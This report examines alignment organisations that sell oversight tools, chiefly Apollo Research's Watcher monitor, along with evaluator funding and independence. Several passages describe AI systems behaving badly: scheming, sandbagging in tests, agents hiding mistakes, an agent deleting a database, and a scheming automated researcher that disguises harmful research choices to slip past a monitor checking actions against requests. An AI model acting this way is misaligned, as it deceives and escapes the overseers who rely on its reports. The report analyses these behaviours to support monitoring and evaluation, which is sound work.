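# When alignment research organisations also sell oversight products

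## What does it mean for an alignment organisation to sell oversight?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and how to tell when they do not. Researchers look for faults such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. Many worry most about scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. Here, "developer" means a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

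Alignment researchers work for AI developers, universities, government institutes and small independent organisations. Some of the independent organisations now test models for a fee or sell oversight products, which are tools and services for testing, monitoring or restraining AI systems. These organisations have a financial interest in the subject on which they publish research.

### Evaluations and monitors

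An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Many older evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and asked it questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes more demanding methods. The institute's testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, can find it. They also ask specialists to probe a model for dangerous help, and they compare people who have an AI assistant with people who have only internet search. For scheming tests, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI let several outside organisations read a model's written reasoning, because a model that deliberately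 underperforms in a test may reveal this only there.

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI system by an organisation other than its developer. The term doesn't specify who chooses the tester, who pays, or who decides what the public may read. In most such tests, the evaluators have had access to the model only through an external interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Developers are the main buyers of third-party evaluations. Governments run some themselves, and companies that use other firms' models also have reasons to want them.

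A monitor is software that reviews what an AI agent does and flags or blocks harmful actions. Unlike an evaluation, which ends in a report, a monitor runs for as long as the agent does. Its value depends on whether it covers the actions that matter and reliably flags the harmful ones, and on whether somebody reviews the flags. The natural customers are companies whose agents can reach their code, files or clients. AI developers also need monitors for their own agents, and outsiders sometimes evaluate those monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Testing a developer's monitor and building a rival one require much of the same knowledge, so somebody with that skill could do either.

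### Four roles in one organisation

Suppose a small organisation discovers that agents sometimes hide their mistakes to finish a task. When it publishes the result, it is acting as a researcher. It becomes an assessor when a developer hires it to look for the same behaviour in an unreleased model, and a vendor when it builds software to detect the behaviour and licenses it to banks. If a ministry then asks it whether the law should require companies to monitor their agents for hidden mistakes, it also becomes a policy adviser. The same dozen people might take on all four roles within two years without ever deciding to change the organisation's purpose. Apollo Research, which became known for its tests for scheming and now also sells a monitoring product, has more than one of these roles.

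The roles are hard to keep apart because specialists are scarce. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' own staff and the evaluators developers hire. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A law that allowed each organisation only one role would remove some conflicts of interest but leave fewer competent people for each job.

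### Who pays, and what they want

Each role tends to bring in a different kind of money.

| Role | Usual source of money | What the payer wants in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | Grants from foundations or public agencies | Published work on a danger that the funder thinks neglected |
| Assessor | A developer's fee, or free use of its models | Expert findings in time for a release, and a report to show to others |
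| Vendor | Customers' subscriptions | A tool that catches harmful actions and raises few false alarms |
| Vendor | Investors' capital | Rising sales and a rising share value |
| Adviser | Often the organisation's other income; sometimes a government contract | Advice that serves the public and not the adviser's own trade |

The developer's fee is the payment with the clearest public terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or in credits towards the cost of running its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors, including METR, refuse payment from developers. Developers pay for different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation (checking whether the developer's own tests were sound), robustness (testing the model by the outsider's own methods) and supplementation (providing expertise or labour that the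 developer lacks). Supplementation is closer to contract work than to judgement, though the same organisation may do both for the same client.

An evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result still hopes for another contract. In an assessed-party-pays arrangement, the party being assessed chooses and pays the evaluator, so a severe evaluator can collect its full fee and then lose the client. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue in a 2026 proposal, published by the Federation of American Scientists, that evaluators have an incentive to be lenient because developers can shop around, and Kalkar and colleagues take up this argument. It rests on incentives rather than a count of softened reports, but Anthropic has conceded part of it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's announcement that it had engaged the consulting firm to evaluate its models from the inside,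 said each company was expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years and acknowledged that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) drew attention to the announcement's admission that pooled or government funding would be better.

Subscriptions come from a much wider group. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 percent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Most of these customers will never train a large model. They want agents that do not delete records or leak data, and they may also want something to show an insurer or a court. Connecticut's pilot scheme for verifying AI systems, enacted in May 2026, offers "evidentiary support" in civil cases to companies that pass, so a favourable assessment could be worth money to them.

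Investors provide money upfront and expect sales to follow. Some organisations that take this money are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. The charter gives directors a reason to turn down a profitable but harmful sale, although investors still want growth.

Vendors often advise governments for free, but this may be worth more to them than any single contract, because a rule that requires evaluation or monitoring creates customers. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months. People who sell these services are among the few who understand them well enough to advise on drafting such rules. Kalkar and colleagues are a mild example. They urge lawmakers to extend verification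 from models to AI in everyday use, and two of the four run a programme that develops methods for testing AI in everyday use. This doesn't make them wrong, and they disclose the connection in a footnote.

Grants also put pressure on researchers, because a foundation has views about which dangers matter, and a researcher who wants the grant renewed knows what those views are. A fair assessment would therefore compare product revenue with the other funding an alignment organisation could rely on, all of which comes from people with preferences.

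### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have worked on the problem of judging people who pay them for longer than anyone in AI has. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains an international code of ethics for the profession, which defines independence in two parts. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence "of mind", lets an assessor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the assessor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This outsider need not be an accountant, but must know the relevant facts and be able to weigh them impartially.

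An evaluator can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. An honest evaluator who owns shares in the developer may reach the right conclusion and still not appear independent. One with no visible ties may still want to please the developer. Because nobody can inspect a state of mind, rules mostly cover what outsiders can see, such as shareholdings, fees and former jobs.

Developers and auditing specialists have begun to draw similar lines for AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial dependence varies with the evaluator's size, since a fee that a firm as large as Accenture would hardly notice could cover half the salaries at a small alignment organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore asks whether revenue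 from a client is "material", meaning that it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. This definition is nearly circular, and because it sets no percentage, it leaves the hard cases to judgement. The proposal is firmer on shares. A lead auditor should own none in the company under audit, but other team members need only disclose theirs, because many experts in the field hold such equity.

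### Five threats to independence

IESBA sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five categories. A "threat" here is a circumstance that could bias that judgement, and identifying one does not imply that anyone has done wrong.

The self-interest threat is that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence the assessor. In AI oversight, this influence can work in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes for a developer's next contract has an incentive to go easy on the current model. A vendor of monitors has an incentive to raise alarm, since every finding that agents misbehave is also an argument for buying a monitor. An organisation that does both has both incentives, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

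A self-review threat arises when an assessor must rely on its own earlier work and may not judge it properly. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine how developers monitor their internal agents. If the developer had bought its monitor from the evaluator, the evaluator would be inspecting its own product. Having a separate team do the inspection would not solve the problem, because the accountants' definition covers work by anyone in the same firm.

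An advocacy threat exists when an assessor promotes a client's position so strongly that the assessor becomes less objective. For example, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues write that the bill would have the government act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator under contract to Anthropic lobbied for this bill, it would have a harder time convincing people that its next report on Anthropic's models was impartial.

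Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the assessor too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. Kalkar and colleagues quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, with shared friends and similar ideas about which risks are real. Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices for months helps them understand its systems far better, but it also increases this threat because they get to know the people whose work they have to criticise.

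The last category is intimidation, in which actual or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. Developers decide who may examine their models and how. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has prompted calls for a legal safe harbour. An evaluator without access to new models has little to evaluate, so the pressure may work even if the developer says nothing.

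One circumstance can create several of these threats at once. Under the code, an accountant who finds a threat above an acceptable level must remove the circumstance that causes it, apply safeguards that reduce it, or turn down the work.

### What the income could change

Selling oversight products could change which threats an alignment organisation studies. A company will pay for software that stops an agent from deleting a database this week, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether models ten times as capable would conceal their aims. Sales could therefore pull researchers towards the immediate problem. They could also fund the research on concealment, or supply records of real agents at work that no grant would buy.

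The second is publication, where assessors already work under limits. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require an assessor to get written approval before publishing, and allow it to reuse its work for research only if the use is non-commercial. A vendor also has its own reasons not to publish, because a description of how a monitor detects misbehaviour is useful to competitors and to anyone who wants to evade the monitor.

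Selling oversight products also affects trust in an organisation's research. The AI Security Institute held that third-party evaluations often draw their legitimacy from independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an opponent of the whole approach, already charges that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, whatever they claim. If an organisation that sells monitors reports that a new model schemes, a sceptical legislator may dismiss the report as salesmanship, which could delay a response even if the report is accurate.

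## Why would an alignment research organisation start selling products?

Apollo Research, based in London, started out with grant funding. Its founders publicly discussed selling products before they had any, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, later published a long argument for selling them.

### From grants to a public benefit corporation

When Apollo Research announced itself in 2023, it was a team of eight who planned to test models for deception, study their inner workings and act as an outside auditor of AI developers. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity that took in donations and handled legal matters for Apollo, which had no charitable status of its own. The founders meant to leave the sponsor within a year but had not decided whether to stay fully non-profit or become a public benefit corporation. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic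 money they could get and whether they could find a product that would both sell and increase safety. They suggested auditing, interpretability tools (software for examining what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as possible products. But they worried that maximising profit from this work would create "obvious perverse incentives", and wrote that ideally philanthropists or the public would pay for everything.

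On Manifund, a charitable funding website, Apollo Research told donors that it had about $1.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. This would fund the existing team for about a year. Apollo thought it could use $5–7 million well in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. Its salaries were between a tenth and a half of those at the leading developers.

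Contracts supplemented the grants. By May 2024 Apollo Research (2024) had seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts, and the British government's AI institute had hired it to build tests for deception. Its staff had doubled to fifteen in about eight months, but its leaders still spent much of their time fundraising, and some good candidates had gone to industry because Apollo could not match the pay or make a firm offer quickly. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), published that December, lists both AI developers and governments among its sources of commercial income. By then Apollo had carried out pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. It had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) generally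 asks clients to pay fair market value.

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. In 2023 the founders had preferred grants and been wary of sales, but now they presented a company as the better way to pursue their mission. They wrote that demand for their research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. They also expected AI safety to become a large market and intended to "build out and shape" it. They did not cite trouble with fundraising, but both 2024 updates describe it as a problem, and it probably played a part.

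Apollo raised a seed round, a young company's first substantial investment, to pay for the product work. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors offered more than it wanted to take, but did not give the size of the round.

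The change also moved intellectual property from a non-profit to a company with investors. Donors had paid for much of the work behind it, so a low price would have benefited the new owners at the charity's expense. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property, and the new company bought it at that value. This is better than letting the buyer set the price. However, Apollo chose the valuer, and its announcement omits both the firm's name and the sum, so donors cannot tell from it whether the price was fair.

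Apollo had not decided what would happen to the non-profit, but aimed to spend its remaining money on the original mission, for example by supporting research on evaluations and scheming. Grants would continue to fund some of the governance work and research. The new company reserved board seats for directors responsible for putting the mission first.

### What Apollo sells

Apollo's product is Watcher, a monitor for AI agents that write and run software, known as coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026), published the day Apollo changed its legal form, describes an early version that searched agents' logs for failures. The long-term plan was to move from single agents to teams of agents, and then to whole "AI agent companies" with their own hierarchies and incentives. Four weeks later, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced Watcher's public launch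 and a partnership with the networking company Tailscale. At launch, Watcher looked for more than twenty kinds of failure, including ignored instructions, deception and dangerous code, and flagged them to the user.

Watcher now also blocks risky actions. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, it compares each action with what the person asked for before the agent carries it out, and gives a reason when it blocks one. If an engineer asks an agent to tidy a configuration file and the agent tries to rebuild the company's live servers, Watcher should stop the command. It also reviews whole sessions for incidents, such as an agent using passwords that nobody gave it. Individuals can install a free version, which Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* announced later in 2026. Teams that want to run Watcher on their own machines contact Apollo.

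Apollo Research most recently put the scale of its monitoring at "trillions of agent tokens a month", tokens being the fragments of text that models read and write. The users are engineering teams at multinationals and at fast-growing companies that build agents. One long agent session can use millions of tokens, so the figure indicates volume but not how many customers there are or what they pay. One named customer is DNV, an assurance company whose engineers, according to the product's website, now leave agents to work unattended for longer. The site also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers as organisations that trust Apollo Research's research. On a page that sells the monitor, it quotes an OpenAI co-founder praising the organisation's work on scheming, not the monitor itself.

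In January Apollo called the product team a separate arm of the organisation, but Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes one monitoring team whose research and product halves "feed into each other". Researchers design monitors, product staff turn them into software, and customers' experience goes back to the researchers. This arrangement is deliberate, since much of the case for having a product depends on researchers learning from it.

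Apollo Research has continued its older work alongside Watcher. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models subvert their own alignment or controls. Apollo also planned a Washington office to help develop policy, adding policy advice to its roles as researcher, assessor and vendor.

### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

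Hobbhahn (2026) gave his reasons in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay that accompanied the January announcement. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, including projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product must make such systems meaningfully safer and make a profit. He is less sure that his argument extends to superintelligence. He compares AI safety to solar power, where research institutes solved the scientific problems and companies took over once manufacturing and adoption became the obstacle. He thinks some parts of AI safety have reached that stage.

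His argument starts with incentives. Before late 2024, scheming and similar failures were mostly theoretical. Since then, researchers have seen what he calls "baby versions" of them, and ordinary users have encountered some too, such as when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. A tool that prevents such failures has to work out whether an agent is doing what the person wanted, which safety researchers also want to know. In cases like this, improving the product for the customer also improves it for safety.

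Hobbhahn also expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of designing tests, attacking models and monitoring agents, and this work improves as an organisation spends more on computing. He guessed that one could usefully spend $10–100 million on it in 2026 or 2027. He would like philanthropists to provide such sums, and they could, but he thinks venture capital usually moves faster. Four months later, Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) said that Apollo hoped to learn how to spend $10–100 million on monitors for coding agents alone.

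Customers are also a source of data. Real agents fail in ways that a researcher might never think to stage. Common failures, unlike scheming, also happen often enough for researchers to test a method, see where it goes wrong and improve it within days. But Apollo receives only some of this data, because most teams run Watcher on their own systems and choose whether to share their sessions. Sessions from the free version do pass through Apollo's servers. The May research agenda also describes training data for monitors as nearly unlimited, because Apollo can generate it. If so, customer data is useful for its realism rather than its quantity.

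Finally, Hobbhahn argues that people who care about extreme risks should build monitors themselves, rather than leave the profitable products to ordinary companies and work on something nobody will pay for. He says someone has to create the market for protection against disasters that have not yet happened, because a company that only follows its customers will react after the harm is done. The people who understand the dangers best also mostly work at non-profits or AI developers, and he thinks a firm without them would struggle to build good tools. He expects the market to be very large if AI takes over much of the economy. Spending on IT security is about 5–10 percent of the IT market, and oversight of AI might reach a similar share. He wants the leading oversight companies to care about extreme risks, partly because they will set the norms for the rest.

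Other firms have entered the market. *'Guardian' Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (Bratton) reports that the software company ServiceNow and several start-ups are developing AI that monitors and stops other companies' agents. Noam Schwartz's company Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic and Google to find their flaws, raised $140 million in August, according to *Schwartz* (Dina, 2026). So general demand for these services exists without an alignment organisation having to create it. Hobbhahn's narrower claim, that purely commercial firms would neglect the failures that matter most, could still be right. In a hiring notice, Apollo Research calls Watcher one of the few security products that try to catch deception and subversion of oversight as well as ordinary security problems, but Apollo is a vendor describing its competitors. A trial of several products on agents that hide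 what they are doing would be much better evidence.

### Does work on today's agents transfer?

Hobbhahn thinks the answer depends almost entirely on whether what a company learns from its product will still help with the far more capable systems that worry him. If it won't, building a product is a distraction. He calls the assumption that it will help "load-bearing" and says that people who reject it should not accept his conclusion.

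Transfer depends on AGI growing out of current systems. Hobbhahn expects AGI to use the transformer, the standard design of today's language models, with far more training by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. He allows for breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but not ones that would make present tools useless. His view looks more likely to be right now than it did in January. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Current models are already taking over the work he uses to define AGI, which leaves less time for a wholly different design to replace them.

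However, a similar design does not guarantee similar problems. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* defends the older, mostly theoretical case for expecting alignment to be very hard. It argues that experiments on current models do little to weaken this case because the two are about different things. On this view, a monitor's success with today's coding agents would be almost no evidence of how well it would handle AGI.

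Transfer also requires some overlap between the failures that customers pay to prevent and the ones that could be catastrophic. Hobbhahn concedes that in many ways there is none. Millions of businesses want to stop leaks of private data, but very few have to worry that a model working inside an AI lab is scheming. He thinks work on everyday failures can still help with catastrophic ones in two kinds of case. In the first, the obstacle is a missing method, and once engineers have a monitor whose scores they can trust, they can easily adapt it to a new kind of failure. In the second, the everyday solution also helps with the extreme problem, as when access controls that keep out human intruders also restrict a misaligned model.

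Access controls are his most convincing example because they work whatever the agent's motives are. Neither a confused agent nor a malicious one can delete a database without its password. The software that intercepts an agent's commands and the log that records them should also work with both kinds of agent, for the same reason. Recognising a harmful command does depend on motives, because a scheming agent would try to make the command look harmless.

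Apollo Research's *Science of scheming* describes how that might happen. An automated AI researcher that schemed competently would do its job without refusing instructions or behaving erratically. But it would choose research directions and training methods that passed its own aims on to later models, and it would have a plausible reason for each choice. Watcher checks an action against what the person asked for, and every one of these actions might fit the request. A review of the whole session could still reveal a pattern, but the reviewer would need some idea of what to look for.

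Apollo's researchers expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable and better at gaming their oversight. By May they had made tests of current models their second priority, behind studying how scheming arises, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In Senate testimony in September, Hobbhahn warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading.

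These statements don't contradict the essay, since a monitor can be useful on a model whose behaviour nobody predicted. Hobbhahn had also considered that models' written reasoning might become unreadable, and he expects their exchanges with other software, such as code, to stay readable for longer. But the statements do weaken one part of the transfer claim. There is good reason to think that monitoring infrastructure will carry over, but much less reason to think that a monitor's judgement will if it has learned from agents whose failures are clumsy and obvious.

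Researchers could test this by tuning one monitor on records of customers' agents and another without them, then seeing which catches more hidden sabotage by a stronger model. In January Hobbhahn wrote that he expected significant transfer from monitoring, but that it had not yet been verified in practice. Some evidence since then suggests that the skills carry over, at least to other present-day systems. Apollo's staff have attacked monitors built by Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI is working with them to fix the vulnerabilities they found.

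Even if transfer holds, it justifies products only where somebody will buy them. Hobbhahn says that almost all theoretical work should stay outside companies, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent with goals. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, for example, probably should not seek profit. He would also leave most work on AI governance to non-profits, or to small teams inside larger organisations that protect them from commercial pressure. Apollo has done roughly this with its own governance team. Other safety research might make a little money without growing enough to interest investors. He suggests doing that work in a small consultancy, a non-profit, or a division that a larger organisation is willing to run at a loss.

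Researchers often have to choose a legal form before they know which of these descriptions fits their work. Hobbhahn proposes that funders pay for six months of exploration, after which the money would become either shares or a donation. This would help researchers who are undecided, although a funder hoping for shares would have a financial reason to steer them towards starting a company.

### Being "pulled sideways"

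Hobbhahn's main worry about his own proposal is that a company will get "pulled sideways", starting with good intentions and then moving, one reasonable step at a time, towards whatever earns more. He gives three examples. One company sells safety evaluations to AI developers, who will pay more for tests of what their models can do and for practice tasks to train them on. Another builds safety monitors, finds that using them to analyse models' capabilities is more profitable, and moves its staff to that work. A third starts by serving developers, finds that there are too few of them, and ends up making products for ordinary businesses without a clear account of how this will help with AGI.

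The third example is close to Apollo's plan. In January, Apollo intended to start with companies at the frontier of building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. It now promises customers on its website that they can give agents bigger tasks and move faster. Unlike the company in his example, Hobbhahn has an explanation of how monitoring transfers. But sales to ordinary businesses cannot show whether that explanation is right, because those customers would pay for a good monitor of coding errors even if it were wrong.

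Hobbhahn also admits to worrying about motivated reasoning, including his own. Almost any decision that trades safety for profit comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run. Selling training tasks that make models more capable might help the company grow and increase its safety budget. Building monitors for failures unrelated to safety might teach its engineers to build better monitors in general. Hobbhahn says both arguments can be true and that it is very hard to tell when they are. The argument about monitors is nearly the same as his reason for selling Watcher. In a shorter version of the essay, he wrote that monitoring has significant transfer "because better methodology generalizes to new failure modes". Telling whether such an argument is sound or self-serving would require measurements of transfer, preferably made by someone who owns no shares in the company.

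A commenter on the essay, drawing on experience of start-ups, thought Hobbhahn was too cautious. They wrote that successful companies usually change direction at least once, and that a founder who insists on a product that is ideal for safety may never find customers. They thought it better to build something that sells and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. That may be good business advice, but Hobbhahn had just warned against this reasoning, which puts off the safety work until the company is rich.

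Another commenter, who was also thinking of building monitors, asked whether "safety monitors" might really be tools that make AI more reliable for business. If companies hold back from using agents because agents make mistakes, a good monitor increases AI use and the income of the firms racing to develop AI. Someone replying from Apollo's side accepted that monitors could make commercial AI more capable and effective, but called the harm very small because faster coding outside the AI labs would hardly affect the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full time. The commenter answered that those people are not all working on monitors, and that developing large models would still become more profitable.

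Apollo's reply is reasonable for a single small vendor, but it fits poorly with the rest of the essay. Hobbhahn imagines oversight as an industry comparable to IT security, and one that companies would need in order to safely hand much of their work to AI. An industry that important would greatly affect how fast companies adopt AI. He can still argue that the added safety justifies faster adoption, but not that the effect on adoption hardly matters.

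The same commenter saw a benefit in monitors that could catch misalignment in real work because researchers lack realistic examples. However, the most instructive cases may contain a customer's private code.

Others discussed whether to be a public benefit corporation (PBC). One doubted that it was worth the trouble, since the head of an ordinary company can also give up profit and call it good for the long term. Somebody from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up that is a PBC, replied that no investor had seemed to mind at the seed stage. That is reassuring for founders, but it may also mean investors do not expect the public purpose to cost them much.

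### The record of other safety companies

Like Hobbhahn, Mawby and Landes (2026) recommend companies. In *AI safety needs startups*, they argue that grants can keep researchers working on the wrong problem for years, whereas a company finds out quickly when nobody wants its product. They also point out that safety philanthropy comes from a few funders whose views can change, while a company that loses one investor can look for another. Similarly, steady income from firms like DNV would make it easier for Apollo to cope with losing a developer's contract. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes helped start a programme that trains founders.

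One reader replied that safety companies have a very bad record and "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The response from the essay's side was that there are too few examples to establish a pattern. It accepted that Anthropic, the strongest example, began as a safety company and is now clearly speeding up AI development, but added that Anthropic had used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The point about too few examples is fair, but a handful of young companies is also too small a sample to show that drift away from safety is rare.

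People disagree even about single companies, such as Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools. Hobbhahn lists it among the companies that make AGI safety products. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes it as a start-up that uses interpretability to make AI more capable. A commenter called this unfair because that is only part of what Goodfire does, though the commenter also wished it did less of it. The campaigner who wrote the piece replied by pointing to Goodfire's website, where the company says it wants to build the next generation of AI. Both agree that Goodfire does some work on capabilities, but they disagree about how much that should count against it.

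If the same critic is right that evaluators are not independent of AI developers, Apollo's independence was already limited when it was a non-profit, and staying a non-profit would not have made it independent.

An organisation can also build tools without becoming a company. Hobbhahn praises Inspect, which helps researchers run evaluations, and Docent, which helps them study what agents have done. Both come from organisations that do not seek profit, though he thinks companies could have built them too. Grants and public money can therefore pay for good software on a smaller scale, which suggests that Apollo's strongest reason for changing was to grow quickly and reach many customers.

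## Who pays the other organisations that evaluate AI?

Apollo Research now gets its money from investors, grants, sales and developers' fees. Most of the other organisations discussed here are non-profits or public bodies, but their legal form is a poor guide to who pays them. Some charge developers for their work and others refuse all money from developers, but even those that refuse it rely on developers for access to models.

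The table compares six of the other organisations that evaluate AI. METR is the evaluator whose employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is an American think tank that promotes independent audits of developers and runs trial audits. Transluce builds software for studying how AI systems behave. SecureBio tests whether models could help somebody cause a biological disaster, and also runs a system for detecting new diseases early. FAR.AI does safety research and consults for developers. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government. "Credits" and "free tokens" both mean that a developer lets an organisation use its models for free.

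| Organisation | Legal form | Main payers | Cash from developers | Access or credits from developers | What it sells | A published sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Non-profit | Foundations and individuals | None | Large amounts of free tokens; inside access for some projects | Advice to the European AI Office | About $17 million (one grant, 2024) |
| AVERI | Non-profit | Foundations, individuals and an insurer | None from companies or their executives; other employees may donate | Credits from six companies | No product | $7.5 million (raised by January 2026) |
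| Transluce | Non-profit | Donors, with about a fifth from earnings | Unclear | Early access to some models | Contract work; its tools are open-source | $11 million (fundraising target, about December 2025) |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Foundations, governments and developers | Yes | Early access to some models | Tests, licences and data for filtering | $17.2 million (one grant, for disease detection only) |
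| FAR.AI | Non-profit | Philanthropy | Yes, up to 10 percent of revenue | Early access to some models | Consulting | None in its consulting policy |
| AI Security Institute | Government body | British taxpayers | Not for its own budget; developers help fund its grants to researchers | Early access to some models | Nothing | £66 million (budget for 2025/26) |

The sums give a sense of scale but cannot be ranked, because only the institute's is a yearly budget.

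### METR's donors and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED that pools money from large philanthropies for a handful of projects each year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant of about $17 million and named the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation among the initiative's backers. METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute.

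A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems. The office has no model of its own, so the contract gives METR no reason to evaluate anyone leniently. But it makes METR a paid adviser to a regulator of the companies that METR asks for access.

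METR has changed its rule about gifts from developers' employees. In *FYI*, a 2025 fundraising appeal, it was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. It gave this as an example of its own conflicting incentives. On its *Why donate?* page, which dates from May 2026 or later, METR tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading developers.

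METR gives no reason there, but employees often hold shares in the company they work for, and a damaging report could make those shares worth less. The old limit was also loose enough that, if METR had raised $10 million in a year, developers' staff could have given $4.9 million of it. The words "at the direction of" probably cover an employee who gives to a charitable fund and then tells the fund to pass the money to METR. The new rule doesn't mention former employees who have kept their shares. It also seems to allow money from a pooled fund that contains employees' donations, if the fund's managers chose METR themselves.

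The stricter rule means METR gives up funding it could use. In the 2025 appeal, METR wrote that its main constraint was hiring, that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, and that developers' rapidly rising pay made this worse. METR has now turned away donors who became rich from that pay.

Free tokens are the main support that METR still accepts from AI developers. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for evaluations are hard to object to, since without them METR's donors would be paying developers to let METR test their products. Free tokens for research and engineering are closer to an ordinary subsidy. If METR's programmers use them to write everyday software, they lower METR's costs much as cash would. METR does not give the tokens' value in its account of its funding, so outsiders cannot compare them with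 its donations.

### AVERI and donations from developers' staff

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI and announced it in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The full $13 million would be about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. AVERI does not plan to become a large-scale auditor.

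AVERI accepts the kind of donation that METR now refuses. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that its donors included several current and former employees of developers, none of them executives, and that no donor supplied a majority of the funding. He told Kahn that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. An employee who wanted to protect a developer from scrutiny would indeed be unlikely to fund a campaign for audits, but an engineer's shares lose value on bad news just as an executive's do. AVERI's rule therefore excludes people who speak for a developer but still allows donations from others with money at stake in it.

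AVERI takes credits from the developers but no cash. In January, Brundage wrote that five companies had offered credits. By August there were six, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for a trial evaluation that summer, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for it.

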